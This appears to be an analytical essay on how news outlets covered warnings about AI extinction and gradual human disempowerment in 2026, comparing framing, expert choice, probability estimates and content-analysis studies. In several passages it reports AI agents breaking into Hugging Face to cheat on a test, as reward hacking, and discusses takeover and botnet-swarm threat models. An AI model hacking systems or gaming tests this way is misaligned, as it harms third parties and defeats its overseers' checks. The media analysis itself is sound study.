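| Gizmodo | Coxon's interviews with other outlets, Hubinger | An old warning has set off a panic | Good timing | Coxon's prophecy suits a campfire | None |

Five of the six articles trace the danger at least partly to competition or commercial pressure, and so present people and companies as a cause. Gizmodo also mentions the race but focuses more on why the post spread. Only Axios judges the software morally, with the word "maliciously", which poorly describes agents that, on the available evidence, were trying to score well on a test.

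The remedies readers see depend partly on which version of a story they read. PBS published Huamani's report on the afternoon of 9 September, with the warning but no proposal from a government. The longer version that Fortune ran the next morning, Huamani's *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), repeats the warning and adds Sanders's plan to pause AI development, the United Nations human rights chief's demand for safety guarantees, and the suspicion that AI companies play up the danger to make their products seem powerful.

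Fortune's headline on that longer version also says Coxon quit in alarm at what he saw in "3 years of working at the lab", but the article says he split those years between two labs. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he had been at Anthropic for only four months. Both versions say his posts reached over 100 million people overnight, but X counts views, and one person can view a post several times.

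The choice of experts is easiest to judge in the CBS News piece because it includes the widest range of outside experts. Max Tegmark and Daniel Kokotajlo fear a loss of control, while Melanie Mitchell and Darrell West think AI is still far from matching human abilities in general. But CBS News introduces Tegmark, the source of its headline, only as a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, and the article takes its definition of "superintelligence" from the institute's petition against it. CBS News should have told readers that the expert and the petition came from the same campaign.

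### The recurring frames

The insider who breaks ranks is the most prominent character in this coverage. Nolan writes that employees are "breaking ranks", and *Scoop* calls Coxon a whistleblower. Whistleblowers normally reveal something hidden, but Ian Krietzberg, who covers AI for Puck News, objects in Forlini's *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (2026) that Coxon disclosed nothing private about either company's practices. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he worried that it might later. He disagreed with the industry's leaders over whether to keep building, though they largely shared his view of the danger. Pachocki had published his own fears two days earlier, and Amodei mostly agreed with Coxon four days afterwards.

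Insiders have an advantage over outside critics because they have seen unreleased models. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) argues that it would be reckless to dismiss them, but cautions that their warnings are "impossible to validate or appraise". Access to unreleased models gives them good evidence about what AI can do this year, but much weaker evidence about what goals a future system would have.

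Deadlines give the story urgency, but they differ. Coxon's thread refers to the end of the decade, and Hubinger's estimate covers the ten years to 2036. IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* reports that Coxon gave a shorter timeline in interviews, telling the Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of 2027 and WIRED that colleagues called the next year or two "crunch time". The 2027 date is for losing control, while the dates in Coxon's thread and Hubinger's estimate are for people dying. NDTV conflates the dates, attributing to Coxon a belief about "the next decade" a few lines before quoting his words about the end of this one.

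Coxon also told CNN that current models posed no risk of extinction because they were not intelligent enough to outsmart people. Hubinger made the same point. Reports often include this reassurance, but below an alarming headline. For example, the summary below the headline of IBTimes UK's *'Everyone Dead'* (2026) reports no evidence that today's AI can seize control independently.

Science fiction plays a surprisingly small part in the coverage. None of the six reports mentions a film, and Nolan's carries a photograph of Anthropic's logo, not a robot. Other coverage does refer to science fiction, sometimes by quoting a source. CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* includes in its summary Coxon's remark that the development of AI "doesn't look that different" from The Terminator. The Turkish outlet Harici linked the film to the countdown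 by noting that the machines' war in The Terminator takes place in 2029. Fox's streaming service has a special on the theme, which Fox News' *New Fox Nation special explores dangers of AI* promotes with an interview with Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety.

The Terminator is easy to remember but gives a misleading idea of the takeover argument. Its machines set out to exterminate people, whereas Soares and others warn that an AI could kill everyone while pursuing some other goal. A reader who has the film in mind will look for hatred and, finding none in a chatbot, may reasonably conclude that there is nothing to fear.

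Another group of articles tries to explain how AI would kill us. Axios lists biological and chemical weapons, attacks on infrastructure and a concentration of power that brings down civilisation. However, it describes a rogue AI developing weapons "for nefarious actors", which mixes the danger of takeover with that of misuse. A terrorist who uses AI to make a pathogen may be using an obedient one, and a takeover need not involve a terrorist.

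Emily Forlini, Fortune's senior AI reporter, complains in a commentary that Coxon offered no emails or screenshots, identified no project that regulators could stop and proposed no legislation. She quotes the journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused him of "vagueposting". Their criticism is fair with regard to company misconduct but less fair as a test of the forecast, because a laboratory could follow all its own rules and still build something it could not control. Forlini also thinks the vagueness might help, because it lets other researchers speak up without proving a case.

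Much of the coverage includes suspicion about motives. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation of up to $2 trillion, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many people took Hubinger's reply as either a public-relations blunder or "fear marketing". Coxon said that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, so he could not gain from a higher price. He still owned shares in OpenAI, which might gain if his warning served as an advertisement for the whole industry, but he had also accused OpenAI of irresponsibility, which makes a promotional motive seem less likely. Giving up his Anthropic shares makes him more believable, but it isn't evidence that he is right.

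### How much of the argument reaches readers?

The six reports explain the steps of the takeover argument very unevenly. Nolan, Axios and CBS News explain that AI might improve itself. Huamani and Townhall quote the phrase "self-improving superintelligence" without explaining it, and Gizmodo leaves the idea out. Nolan and CBS News also explain that developers cannot reliably control what their systems aim for. The clearest explanation comes from Marks, who says in Nolan's report that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

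None of the six articles explains why an AI with some unrelated goal would seek power, the step Carlsmith's argument depends on most. Without that explanation, readers have to work out for themselves why very intelligent machines would kill people. Townhall comes closest, apparently without intending to. It reports that OpenAI's agents targeted Hugging Face because they expected the break-in to help them cheat on their test. This is a small example of instrumental convergence, but the article doesn't connect it to the prediction in its headline.

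Amodei's television interview did better at explaining a related point, how a machine could acquire a bad habit without being evil and without anyone intending it. Cooper asked why OpenAI's agents had attacked a company when nobody had told them to. According to Mint's *'World has to work together...'*, Amodei answered that training shapes how models behave later, and that developers sometimes mistakenly include training exercises that reward cheating or hacking. His answer also presents the problem as one that more time and care could fix, which supports his case for slowing down rather than stopping.

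Short news reports can't contain all of Carlsmith's reasoning, and a resignation is news even if the reporter never examines the theory behind it. But outlets published many articles about the same few posts, so space was not the only constraint. Two weeks after the resignation, Linehan (2026) wrote in a media column for The Irish Times, *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, that the coverage was uncomfortably short on answers.

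### What happens to the percentages

Hubinger's personal estimate was more than 10% over the next decade. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) keeps the decade but changes "more than 10%" to 10%. Financial Express is more careful, noting that the figure is not Anthropic's official position and that Hubinger considers the risk from today's models low. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) leaves the number out of its headline and summary and uses the space for Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan. That admission may be more useful news than the number, since Hubinger is well placed to know what his own team has and hasn't worked out.

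Of the six reports in the table, only Nolan's and CBS News' give Hubinger's figure. Huamani, Townhall and Gizmodo give no probability. Axios lists other people's estimates, from 99.99% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy) down to the AI researcher Yann LeCun's view that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. It says there is no scientific way to determine the odds and quotes Hinton, whose own estimate is 10% to 20%, calling such numbers "a wild guess".

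None of these reports shows how anyone arrived at a number. Some also compare figures that refer to different events. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* puts Hinton's chance of human extinction next to Amodei's 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include outcomes well short of extinction. Nolan compares Hubinger's figure for the chance that everybody dies with a typical answer of 10% in AI Impacts' 2022 survey, which asked about extinction and similarly severe outcomes together.

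Axios compares the 10% estimate to a hypothetical warning from Boeing's head of safety, just before take-off, that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. The comparison shows why the public was shocked, since few people would accept such a risk, however the engineer had estimated it. But it also makes the estimate seem firmer than it is. Aircraft engineers have crash records and test results, whereas Axios itself notes that inside an AI lab "10%" can stand for enormous uncertainty.

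Amodei told Cooper that he used to give such percentages but now finds them misleading, because they make the future sound like "a roll of the dice". He prefers to say that the risk is very low if the industry takes the right path and higher if it takes the wrong one. To use invented figures, suppose there is an 80% chance of taking the right path, where the risk is 2%, and a 20% chance of taking the wrong one, where it is 42%. The overall risk is 10% (1.6% plus 8.4%). From that figure alone, readers can't tell that the wrong path is 21 times as dangerous, which is what a voter or a minister would most need to know.

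Amodei's answer is better than a bare percentage, but it doesn't specify which path is which. He told Cooper that going too slowly would also be dangerous, because the wrong people would then be in charge of the technology. By that reasoning, Anthropic's continued work belongs to the right path, which is the point Coxon resigned over. Headline writers had trouble conveying such a conditional view. The full headline of IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI* also attributes a deadline to him, "this decade", although he said in the interview that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high" and declined to settle on a number.

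### The Guardian's check of six claims

In September, The Guardian took six striking statements about AI, named who had made each one, and asked experts whether it was well founded. *AI可能殺光所有人類、美中競賽不能停？*, a report from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, and the Russian newspaper Moskovsky Komsomolets both describe the results.

Amodei made the most concrete claim in his essay, writing that in six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a well-known AI sceptic, thought the fear deserved some attention but said it was absurd to think the whole internet was vulnerable. Much of the internet runs on equipment belonging to Cloudflare, Google and Amazon, and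 he doubted that anyone could disable or control those companies for long without a government's help. He also cited the UK AI Security Institute's finding that Anthropic's Mythos model could break into only small, weakly defended systems on its own.

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, said that it is hard to design a botnet that survives across the internet's many kinds of system, and that traffic tends to route around damage. Niels Rogge, an engineer who has worked at Hugging Face, blamed the July break-in on poor human supervision and the huge amount of computing power available to OpenAI.

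Woodward's objection is the strongest because it would also apply to a more capable attacker. The institute's finding describes what Mythos could do when tested, whereas Amodei was predicting what models would do up to a year later. Neither expert rules out serious damage to individual websites or companies, and Marcus expected that less protected sites could be attacked. Amodei was probably right to expect more capable swarms, but probably exaggerated when he wrote "the entire internet".

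Hubinger's estimate was much harder to check. Heidy Khlaaf repeated her objection that such claims cannot be proved or disproved, and a source familiar with Anthropic's thinking conceded that the exact odds are probably unknown. The Guardian could establish that the estimate rests on no agreed method, but not whether it is too high or too low.

Some people also questioned the motives behind the warnings. Musk, who had backed Amodei's call for a slowdown, also described the wider campaign as a kind of psychological operation, long in preparation. Critics suspect the large AI companies of wanting rules that smaller rivals could not afford to follow. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI, doubted that there was any such scheme, because slowing down is against the interests of companies about to sell shares worth trillions. His point counts against the theory that the warnings are only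 a sales pitch, but less so against the critics' theory, since a slowdown that also held back every competitor might benefit the market leaders.

The Guardian also examined a claim by Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, that superintelligent AI posed a threat on the scale of nuclear weapons or greater. Toby Ord agreed, and thought there would be almost no way back once people had built an AI beyond human abilities. RAND's researchers considered the narrower question of whether AI could itself cause a nuclear launch. They thought the safeguards on nuclear command systems would prevent that, provided officials kept AI out of the systems that manage the weapons. But AI-generated disinformation might still persuade leaders that an enemy was about to strike.

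Checking claims one at a time makes it easier to see what evidence each needs. Network engineers can examine a claim about the internet, and financial records can help with a claim about motives. Of the claims about AI's dangers, readers will soon be able to judge only Amodei's, because his twelve months end in September 2027.

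## How does the press present the gradual view?

On 19 October 2026, five weeks after Amodei's interview with Anderson Cooper, CBS News published an article devoted to gradual disempowerment, *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop*. With no resignation or break-in to report, its reporter, Shaun Raviv, opens with the AI assistants that technology companies seem to release almost daily, and jokes that another will have come out before the article does. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a non-profit that supports news coverage of AI, funds his position.

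The word "doom" in the headline comes from coverage of extinction, and CBS News attached a video whose title is about AI threatening humanity with extinction. "Hardest to stop" slightly overstates the source. Kulveit and colleagues wrote only that preventing disempowerment may be harder than preventing AI systems from pursuing openly harmful goals, while the headline suggests a ranking of every doom scenario.

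### Hammer Co.

Raviv explains the process with an invented hammer company. Its chief executive has known the workers' families for years and doesn't want to dismiss anyone. Then a technology company releases "Hammer Bots", which make hammers far faster than people can, along with AI agents that run the business side. A competitor buys them. Customers want the cheapest hammer and don't care who made it, so the chief executive has to replace the staff or go out of business. Raviv then asks readers to imagine the same choice at every company, for every job.

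This story accurately presents the paper's argument about competition, with no greedy people and no misbehaving machines. Jay Chooi, who runs Robocurve, a company that measures what AI-driven robots can do, tells CBS News that AI could "take over the world just by continuing to do what it's supposed to do". His comment would show readers who knew only the takeover story that obedient AI can also be dangerous.

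The example leaves out the effect on customers, though. If every company dismissed its staff, few people would have wages to spend on hammers. Kulveit and colleagues treat this as a central part of the problem, but Raviv moves from lost jobs to lost skills.

### Fading skills

In Raviv's account, people who hand more and more work to AI come to depend on it for decisions, forget how to do the work themselves, and become less able to understand or resist what it decides. He warns near the start that users could become thoughtless "approvers", and he asks how long it would take for people to forget the finer points of making hammers. Most of his support comes from Margaret Mitchell, a Hugging Face researcher who co-wrote a different paper on human oversight. She asks what would happen if a system broke down, nobody knew how to fix it, and it couldn't fix itself.

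The abstract of the Kulveit paper doesn't mention fading skills. Raviv gets to the paper's main argument, about institutions that no longer need people, later in the article, when Kulveit compares a future state run on AI to today's oil states. Raviv also retells the hammer story with armies. In this version, if the United States lets AI make decisions in battle, its enemies will be pressured to do the same, because human soldiers need food and rest and human commanders can plan for only a limited number of situations.

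Raviv says little about culture. He mentions damage to human creativity but doesn't explain how culture made by and for AI could escape human influence. His account of the danger also omits the difference between relative and absolute disempowerment, so readers can't tell whether to expect a comfortable life without power or a struggle for food and land.

The emphasis on skills affects which remedies seem sensible. Suppose the former workers of Hammer Co. keep in practice by making hammers at weekends. If the bots failed, they could step in, which would address Mitchell's worry. But the company still wouldn't need them in an ordinary week, so they couldn't put pressure on it by striking, and the state would have no wages of theirs to tax.

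Raviv first proposes that officials track how much work people are ceding to AI and which specific jobs it can do, such as call-centre work. Mitchell wants companies to go further and add "strategic friction", meaning points in a process where a person has to stop and look. She thinks both AI developers and the organisations that use AI could do this, although the technology industry generally tries to make its products frictionless.

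The Hammer Co. example shows the difficulty with her proposal. A company that makes its bots wait for a human check will probably produce more expensive hammers, and its customers will go to a competitor that skips the check. This friction could survive if the law required it of every company, or if it prevented enough expensive mistakes to pay for itself. Kulveit seems to have this problem in mind when he tells Raviv that people will probably lose if they simply compete with machines.

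### A gradual story beside a takeover story

The public broadcaster NPR covered the takeover view in September 2025, around the time Yudkowsky and Soares's book came out. Kaste's *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh* features Nate Soares, who says he spent about ten years trying to work out how to make AI go well and has given up on the technical problem. The table compares the two stories using Entman's four functions.

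| | Gradual view: CBS News, October 2026 | Takeover view: Kaste, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Main sources** | Chooi, Kulveit and Mitchell | Soares |
| **Problem** | People hand over work and decisions until they can no longer oversee AI or resist those in power | A superhuman AI could act quickly to wipe people out |
| **Cause** | Competition between companies and between states, with customers who want low prices | AI is advancing too fast for researchers to work out how to align it |
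| **Judgement** | Very little: the chief executive dismisses people reluctantly, and Mitchell criticises the industry's dislike of friction | "Safety" is too mild a word for the situation (Soares) |
| **Remedy** | Measure what AI takes over, and keep people involved at set points | Hit the brakes |

Kaste can describe a possible killer and give a remedy in three words. In Raviv's story, ordinary people do everything that leads to the loss of control. They sell the bots, buy them, choose the cheaper hammer and dismiss the staff, and most of them have a decent excuse. A reader who wants to prevent this outcome has no single company to blame or action to demand.

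Raviv's three main sources all share the concern. Chooi puts gradual disempowerment at the top of his list and considers it as worrying as engineered pandemics. Raviv describes Robocurve's business but doesn't mention that it is close to the first remedy he proposes. A bigger weakness is that his explanation includes no economist who expects new work to replace the old. He asks readers to imagine a world where a person is never the best candidate for any job, and the rest of his explanation depends on that assumption. By contrast, CBS News' September article on Tegmark and Kokotajlo included two experts who doubted that AI was close to matching people in general.

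### How Vox and The Decoder told it earlier

In 2019, Vox covered Christiano's post *What failure looks like* and described a gradual loss of control, seven years before CBS News promised readers something new. Comments under the post quote some of the Vox article. Vox explained that the "whimper" scenario was about human irrelevance more than extinction, with people becoming "agents of machines we created". Christiano thought this part was fairly close to what he meant.

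Vox misread the "bang", Christiano's warning about AI systems that seek influence. Christiano meant influence in a broad sense, and he gave control of the military as a central example. Vox took him to mean social influence, the kind a founder needs with investors or a campaigner needs with members of Congress. On that reading, the danger is a program that becomes extremely good at persuading people.

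Carl Shulman, one of the commenters, put much of the blame on Christiano, arguing that the post's wording systematically led readers to think no robot army would seize control. Christiano accepted that he had miscommunicated how the story ends and that the word "influence" probably gave people the wrong idea. He also agreed that a robot takeover would follow the "whimper", perhaps about a year later. He had focused on the earlier period because he thought it was the last time people could act, and because audiences tend to react to killer robots with disbelief. Vox had therefore softened an account that was already milder than what Christiano expected to happen.

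*The Decoder*, a technology news site, made no comparable mistake when it covered the Kulveit paper in February 2025. Its article *Study warns* reports that gradual disempowerment could end in an existential catastrophe in which people can never regain control. It covers the economy, culture and the state, distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment in each, and lists the researchers' proposals, including taxes and AI delegates. In places it follows the paper's abstract almost word for word.

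That closeness also weakens The Decoder's report, which mentions a lack of "cultural antibodies" without explaining what they are, quotes nobody from outside the research team, and has no example like Hammer Co. to help readers picture the process. Someone who read only this report would know that culture was part of the argument but would struggle to explain why. The hammer story on CBS News is easier to retell, but people who read only that coverage might conclude that the main thing was to keep practising. Wei Dai, another commenter on Christiano's post, had worried that vivid stories could stick in readers' minds and make one risk look like the only one.

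### Bigger than extinction?

In September 2026, some commentators responded to the extinction warnings with the gradual view. *The AI race has a bigger risk than extinction*, a column in The Indian Express by a corporate adviser named Sridharan, starts from Amodei's essay, Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's estimate. Sridharan doubts the estimate because nobody has an empirical method for calculating the odds of extinction from an intelligence that doesn't exist yet. He thinks the real danger is that people will gradually give up their ability to decide, until they are responsible for decisions they no longer truly make.

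Sridharan's ranking of the two dangers is hard to defend. In the middle of the column, he calls surrendered judgement the "more immediate" danger, which is a claim about timing, but the headline and closing paragraphs present it as the bigger danger. He doesn't explain why losing the power to decide would be worse than everyone dying, and he has no better method than Hubinger for working out how likely it is. He makes a stronger, more modest point that a government can protect people's ability to intervene without first deciding whether AI will kill everyone.

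Sridharan also gives a reason to doubt the friction that Mitchell recommends. A person "in the loop" who can't follow a system's reasoning, test its conclusions or step in fast enough may be legally responsible while controlling very little. An employee of Hammer Co. who approves 400 production plans a day would slow the bots down without overseeing them. Sridharan therefore wants independent tests of AI systems and a reliable way to withdraw their access. He attributes the danger to opaque systems and rivalry between nations, though, and doesn't discuss wages or taxes, so a reader would learn the gradual view's conclusion without the economic argument for it.

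A headline that plays down extinction in favour of a duller danger may have little to do with the gradual view. In *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god*, a Live Science opinion article from the same month, a physicist who helped set up an AI institute at the University of Surrey predicts that AI will most likely end in disappointment. He points out that AI depends on electricity, cooling, chips and technicians, so people could usually stop a hostile system by cutting off one of them. He worries more about incomplete systems that pursue narrow objectives. Gradual disempowerment requires nearly the opposite, AI that works so well that nobody can afford to employ people instead.

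Other writers accept that humanity will lose power but don't find the prospect frightening. *Updated thoughts on AI risk* (2026), a post on the economics blog Noahpinion, followed one that had called human disempowerment inevitable. The blogger attributes the earlier post's gloomy tone to a bad mood. A future in which AI runs civilisation and protects a mostly useless humanity now seems to the blogger sad but "not particularly terrifying", though the blogger had become much more worried since 2023 about AI that would kill people. The post disputes whether a comfortable loss of power is a catastrophe, but doesn't deny that the loss would last. News reports mostly pass over this question of values.

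### The language of takeover

Editors and authors often describe gradual loss in words that suggest a sudden one. Homeland Security News Wire titled its interview with Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher at RAND, *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, though he thinks there may be no clear moment of takeover. He and the mathematician Alvin Moon modelled three ways people could lose their agency, meaning their capacity to set and pursue their own goals. Organisations could automate people out of decisions. AI systems could in effect become voting members of the groups that decide. AI could also control the agenda by choosing which options people see.

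Boudreaux considers control of the agenda the subtlest of these. For example, a city council might vote on where to build a hospital after an AI has narrowed 60 possible sites to three. The councillors would debate and vote as before, but they would never hear about the other 57. Each decision to delegate may be reasonable, but Boudreaux worries about the combined effect of thousands or millions of them. He would track how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks a system handles. These indicators are more specific than the ones in the CBS News article, and reporters could write about changes in them, such as a fall in the share of recommendations that officials override.

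In *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!*, a book extract published by Live Science, the biophysicist Gregory Stock treats slow dependence on AI as comedy. He imagines an AI that decides to make people its minions by convincing them that it serves them. It would have them build power stations, make chips, mine rare earths, carry phones everywhere and connect it to their weapons. Stock observes that people are already doing all this. He writes that if such an AI ever wanted to get rid of humanity, it could wait a century while people came to rely on it for everything, and then switch itself off.

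Stock doesn't believe in the doomsday scenarios, and the extract is partly a joke about them. He turns slow dependence into a story by giving the machine a voice, a motive and a plan. The joke works because real people are building the power stations for their own reasons. Kulveit and colleagues make the same argument without the scheming machine. A reader who remembered only the plot would remember another story about a treacherous AI.

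### When it becomes a story about jobs

Some coverage describes the early steps of the gradual view without making any existential claim, as in the Axios report by Irwin and Brown on missing white-collar jobs. The report describes a shortfall in hiring with several possible causes, so there are few dramatic layoffs and no one obvious to blame. The remedy it presents is Gene Sperling's plan to preserve work. This is the closest the report comes to the argument about lost leverage, but Sperling is concerned with wages and working conditions.

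Journalists reporting on hiring figures are often right to leave out permanent disempowerment, because presenting those figures as the first stage of humanity's decline would go far beyond the evidence. But someone who reads only such reports could easily assume that the worst outcome of automation is a decade of poor job prospects for graduates.

Business commentary can reduce the subject further, to public relations. The Irish Times' *AI has an awful image problem* (April 2026) cites a Stanford University report in which 73% of AI experts, but only 23% of the American public, expected AI to have a positive effect on people's jobs. An NBC poll put AI's net favourability among voters aged 18 to 34 at minus 44. The column partly blames industry executives for promising cures and abundance while also warning of job losses and existential risk. It suggests opinion may change as people discover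 the benefits for themselves.

The column takes the public's fears seriously. It calls the Luddites rational, because ordinary workers waited decades to benefit from the industrial revolution, and it notes that people can identify the jobs AI threatens more easily than they can imagine the ones it may create. But the comparison assumes that the benefits eventually arrive. The headline about an image problem also makes the gap between experts and the public look like something for the industry to manage, and the column doesn't mention that some researchers think the public might be too optimistic.

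In February 2026, Matt Shumer, the head of a small AI company, reached tens of millions of people with *Something Big Is Happening*, an essay about job loss. He compared the moment to the weeks before the COVID-19 pandemic and warned that AI would soon do to other office work what it was already doing to programming. Much of his advice was for individuals, such as using the best models every day and building up savings. That is sensible for one worried accountant, but it treats automation as a matter of personal preparation. If every accountant follows it, they will all use AI more but gain no influence over how their firms or governments use it.

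### The guides to the debate

In mid-September, the news agency AFP published a guide to the people arguing about AI. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, ran it as *Doomers and boosters*, and Africanews (2026) ran the same text with a heading for each of the guide's three camps.

| Camp in the AFP guide | Who is in it | What they want |
|---|---|---|
| The doomers | Amodei, Hinton, Bengio, Tegmark, Yudkowsky | To warn people that AI is dangerous, and in some cases to pause it |
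| Build, build, build | The investors Marc Andreessen and David Sacks, Garry Tan of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, the researcher Yann LeCun | Faster development, with little or no regulation |
| Proceeding with caution | OpenAI under Altman, Google, Microsoft, Amazon | To talk about safety while keeping on good terms with Washington |

The guide has no separate category for the gradual view. AFP doesn't name any of the Kulveit paper's authors and never mentions jobs or the possibility that people could lose control without a revolt. The guide also leaves out the present-harms view. It puts LeCun among the boosters because he considers the warnings of existential danger overblown, although someone could agree with him about that and still want AI heavily regulated.

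The middle camp consists entirely of large companies, rather than people with intermediate fears. AFP describes their caution as typical of corporations that don't want to end up on the wrong side of a political fight. This plausibly explains their strategy, but readers learn nothing about the outcomes between extinction and a technological boom. The guide also puts Amodei and Yudkowsky in one camp, although only Amodei is building the technology.

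Euronews published a guide in 13 languages whose title, *Doomers vs boosters* (2026), reduces the debate to two sides. The guide's summary describes Amodei as warning that AI could wipe out humanity and Huang as calling this nonsense.

AFP's camps differ mainly over how fast companies should build AI and how much governments should restrain them. These disputes are real, and they were the newsworthy ones in the week after Coxon's resignation. But Kulveit and colleagues also worry about how companies and governments use the AI they already have. David Krueger, the co-author who holds both views, would fit among AFP's doomers. Readers who found him there would have no reason to suspect that he also worries about a chief executive who buys Hammer Bots that work as advertised.

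## What have systematic studies of AI coverage found?

AFP's guide doesn't include the gradual view, but a handful of articles can't show how often the press leaves it out. To measure that, researchers use content analysis, in which people or software sort many texts by the same rules and count the results. In the studies that checked for existential risk, it appeared in a small part of the coverage. Researchers disagree about how much alarm the coverage conveys, and the classification schemes described below have no category for gradual disempowerment.

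### Before ChatGPT

Early studies found that press coverage of AI was mostly favourable but becoming more critical. Chuan and colleagues examined five American newspapers from 2009 to 2018. They found that negative articles made up a growing share of AI coverage as it expanded, according to *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025). The frames Chuan's team used already included two for technology that gets out of hand, "Pandora's box" and "runaway train".

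An analysis of 3,098 articles, published between 2010 and 2021 in The New York Times, The Guardian, Wired and Gizmodo, also found that coverage became more critical. Software grouped the articles by vocabulary, and the researchers treated each of the 14 groups as a frame. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, point out that these frames, such as "AI & Healthcare", are largely topics. An article about hospitals could present AI as a help or a threat. The 2010–2021 analysis also included a search for four risks: surveillance, biased data, cybercrime and cyberwar, and disinformation. An article about extinction would not have been counted as mentioning a risk unless it also mentioned one of those four. One journalist, Cade Metz, wrote more than 200 of the articles, so his habits could have affected the totals.

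Zai and colleagues studied one quality newspaper and one tabloid each from the United States, Britain, Germany and Switzerland. Their sample ends on 17 November 2022, 13 days before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Eleven trained coders read the articles and recorded each frame, who expressed it, and whether it favoured AI. A "progress" frame about AI's practical uses and concrete dangers was the most common, at 35.5% of the total, and was mostly favourable. Frames about the technology's limits and uncertainties were second, at 16%.

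The researchers then had software analyse the same coverage. It also found that the progress frame was the most common, but classified its tone as mostly unfavourable. Zai and colleagues think the software got the tone wrong because it relied on combinations of words without accounting for context. An article praising a program that detects tumours, for instance, contains many grim words. The software also identified about a third of the voices in the debate as politicians, compared with 3.2% in the human coding. It counted politicians whom the articles only mentioned, and missed many journalists, who rarely name themselves in their own reports. A study that relies on software alone could therefore reach the opposite conclusion about tone from one that relies on human readers.

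### A cautious press in three American dailies

*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) gives the most detailed picture of calm coverage. Three graduate students coded 208 articles from The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal in which AI was a central topic. About 90% focused on the present, mostly on products already in use. More than half mentioned the technology's shortcomings, and complaints that AI had failed to live up to its promises were more common than grand predictions. One New York Times article presented IBM's Watson, once a symbol of technical brilliance, as a warning about exaggerated claims.

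Only a few articles mentioned a threat to humanity's existence, and only five mentioned a fear of massive job losses. The word "superintelligence" almost never appeared, and writers who used it tended to criticise the idea as unrealistic.

Benefits outweighed costs in 46% of the articles, and costs outweighed benefits in 37%. The Wall Street Journal, by far the most favourable of the three papers, published 100 of the 208 articles. If each paper counted equally, the figures would be about 42% and 40%. The choice of sources made a bigger difference. Benefits outweighed costs in 71% of the articles that quoted only people invested in the AI product under discussion, but in 12% of those that quoted only other people or nobody.

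Vicsek and colleagues conclude that this was not a period of hype, which they define as very positive language combined with rising media attention. They acknowledge that this definition excludes coverage dominated by extinction warnings, and suggest that future studies also look for "doomsday hype", which combines high expectations of AI's abilities with an emphasis on catastrophe.

### Alarm after the launch

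Ryazanov and colleagues collected 5,846 articles that mention AI from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, covering the six months before ChatGPT's launch and the six months after it. Media attention rose tenfold after the launch, and experts and political leaders became more prominent. The articles also associated AI more closely with danger, and the kinds of threat they described changed.

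Ryazanov and colleagues use the word "frame" in a different sense from Entman. They used software to label 49,120 sentences with "semantic frames", which are standard situations with roles to fill. The frame *Warning* appears both in a sentence about why artists are warning against AI-generated images, where the artists fill the role of speaker, and in a sentence where scientists warn of extinction. Counting these labels shows how often people in the news warn about AI, but someone has to read the sentences to find out what the warnings are about. Two annotators did this for a sample of 200 sentences on danger.

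University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study by João Magalhães and Rik Smit of The New York Times, the Dutch paper De Volkskrant and Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023. They found that the newspapers treated AI's impact as unavoidable but its course as uncertain. They call the coverage a "mediated technological drama" rather than either hype or alarm. In this drama, governments, companies, experts and citizens struggle for power, and journalists take part in the story they are telling.

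All three newspapers compared AI to nuclear weapons or to the effects of climate change. These comparisons suggest different kinds of danger, since a nuclear war could be over in hours while emissions do their damage over decades. The newspapers also made AI's advance seem inevitable, which matters for both the catastrophic and gradual views because it makes a halt seem pointless before anyone has argued against one. Magalhães thinks this sense of inevitability serves the large technology companies, and that journalists should have given more space to people who call for radical resistance.

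### Why the findings conflict

Vicsek and colleagues published their study in 2026, but the articles they coded appeared between July 2021 and June 2022, at least five months before ChatGPT's release. The articles Ryazanov and colleagues collected run to the end of May 2023, so they include coverage of the open letter calling for a pause and of Hinton's departure from Google. Those events could explain part of the rise in talk of danger, and the researchers do not claim that ChatGPT caused it.

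The two teams also studied different publications. Vicsek and colleagues chose three prestigious newspapers with paywalls. Ryazanov and colleagues left out sites that require a subscription, including The New York Times and The Washington Post, and kept sites such as the BBC, Fox News, the Daily Mail and The Sun, which they argue reach more of the public.

The rules for counting differed too. Vicsek and colleagues included an article only if AI appeared in its title or first paragraph, and the coders then judged the balance of the whole text. Ryazanov and colleagues analysed every sentence that mentioned AI. A single alarming remark about AI late in an otherwise positive article could therefore add to their measure of danger without changing how Vicsek's coders classified the article.

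Some of the conflict disappears when the level of alarm is separated from the change in it. In an invented example, 2 out of 100 articles discuss extinction in the months before the launch, and 40 out of 1,000 do afterwards. The share has doubled and the number of such articles has risen twentyfold, but 96% of articles still don't discuss extinction. One researcher could truthfully report a surge of alarm, while another could truthfully report that the press mostly writes about everyday uses.

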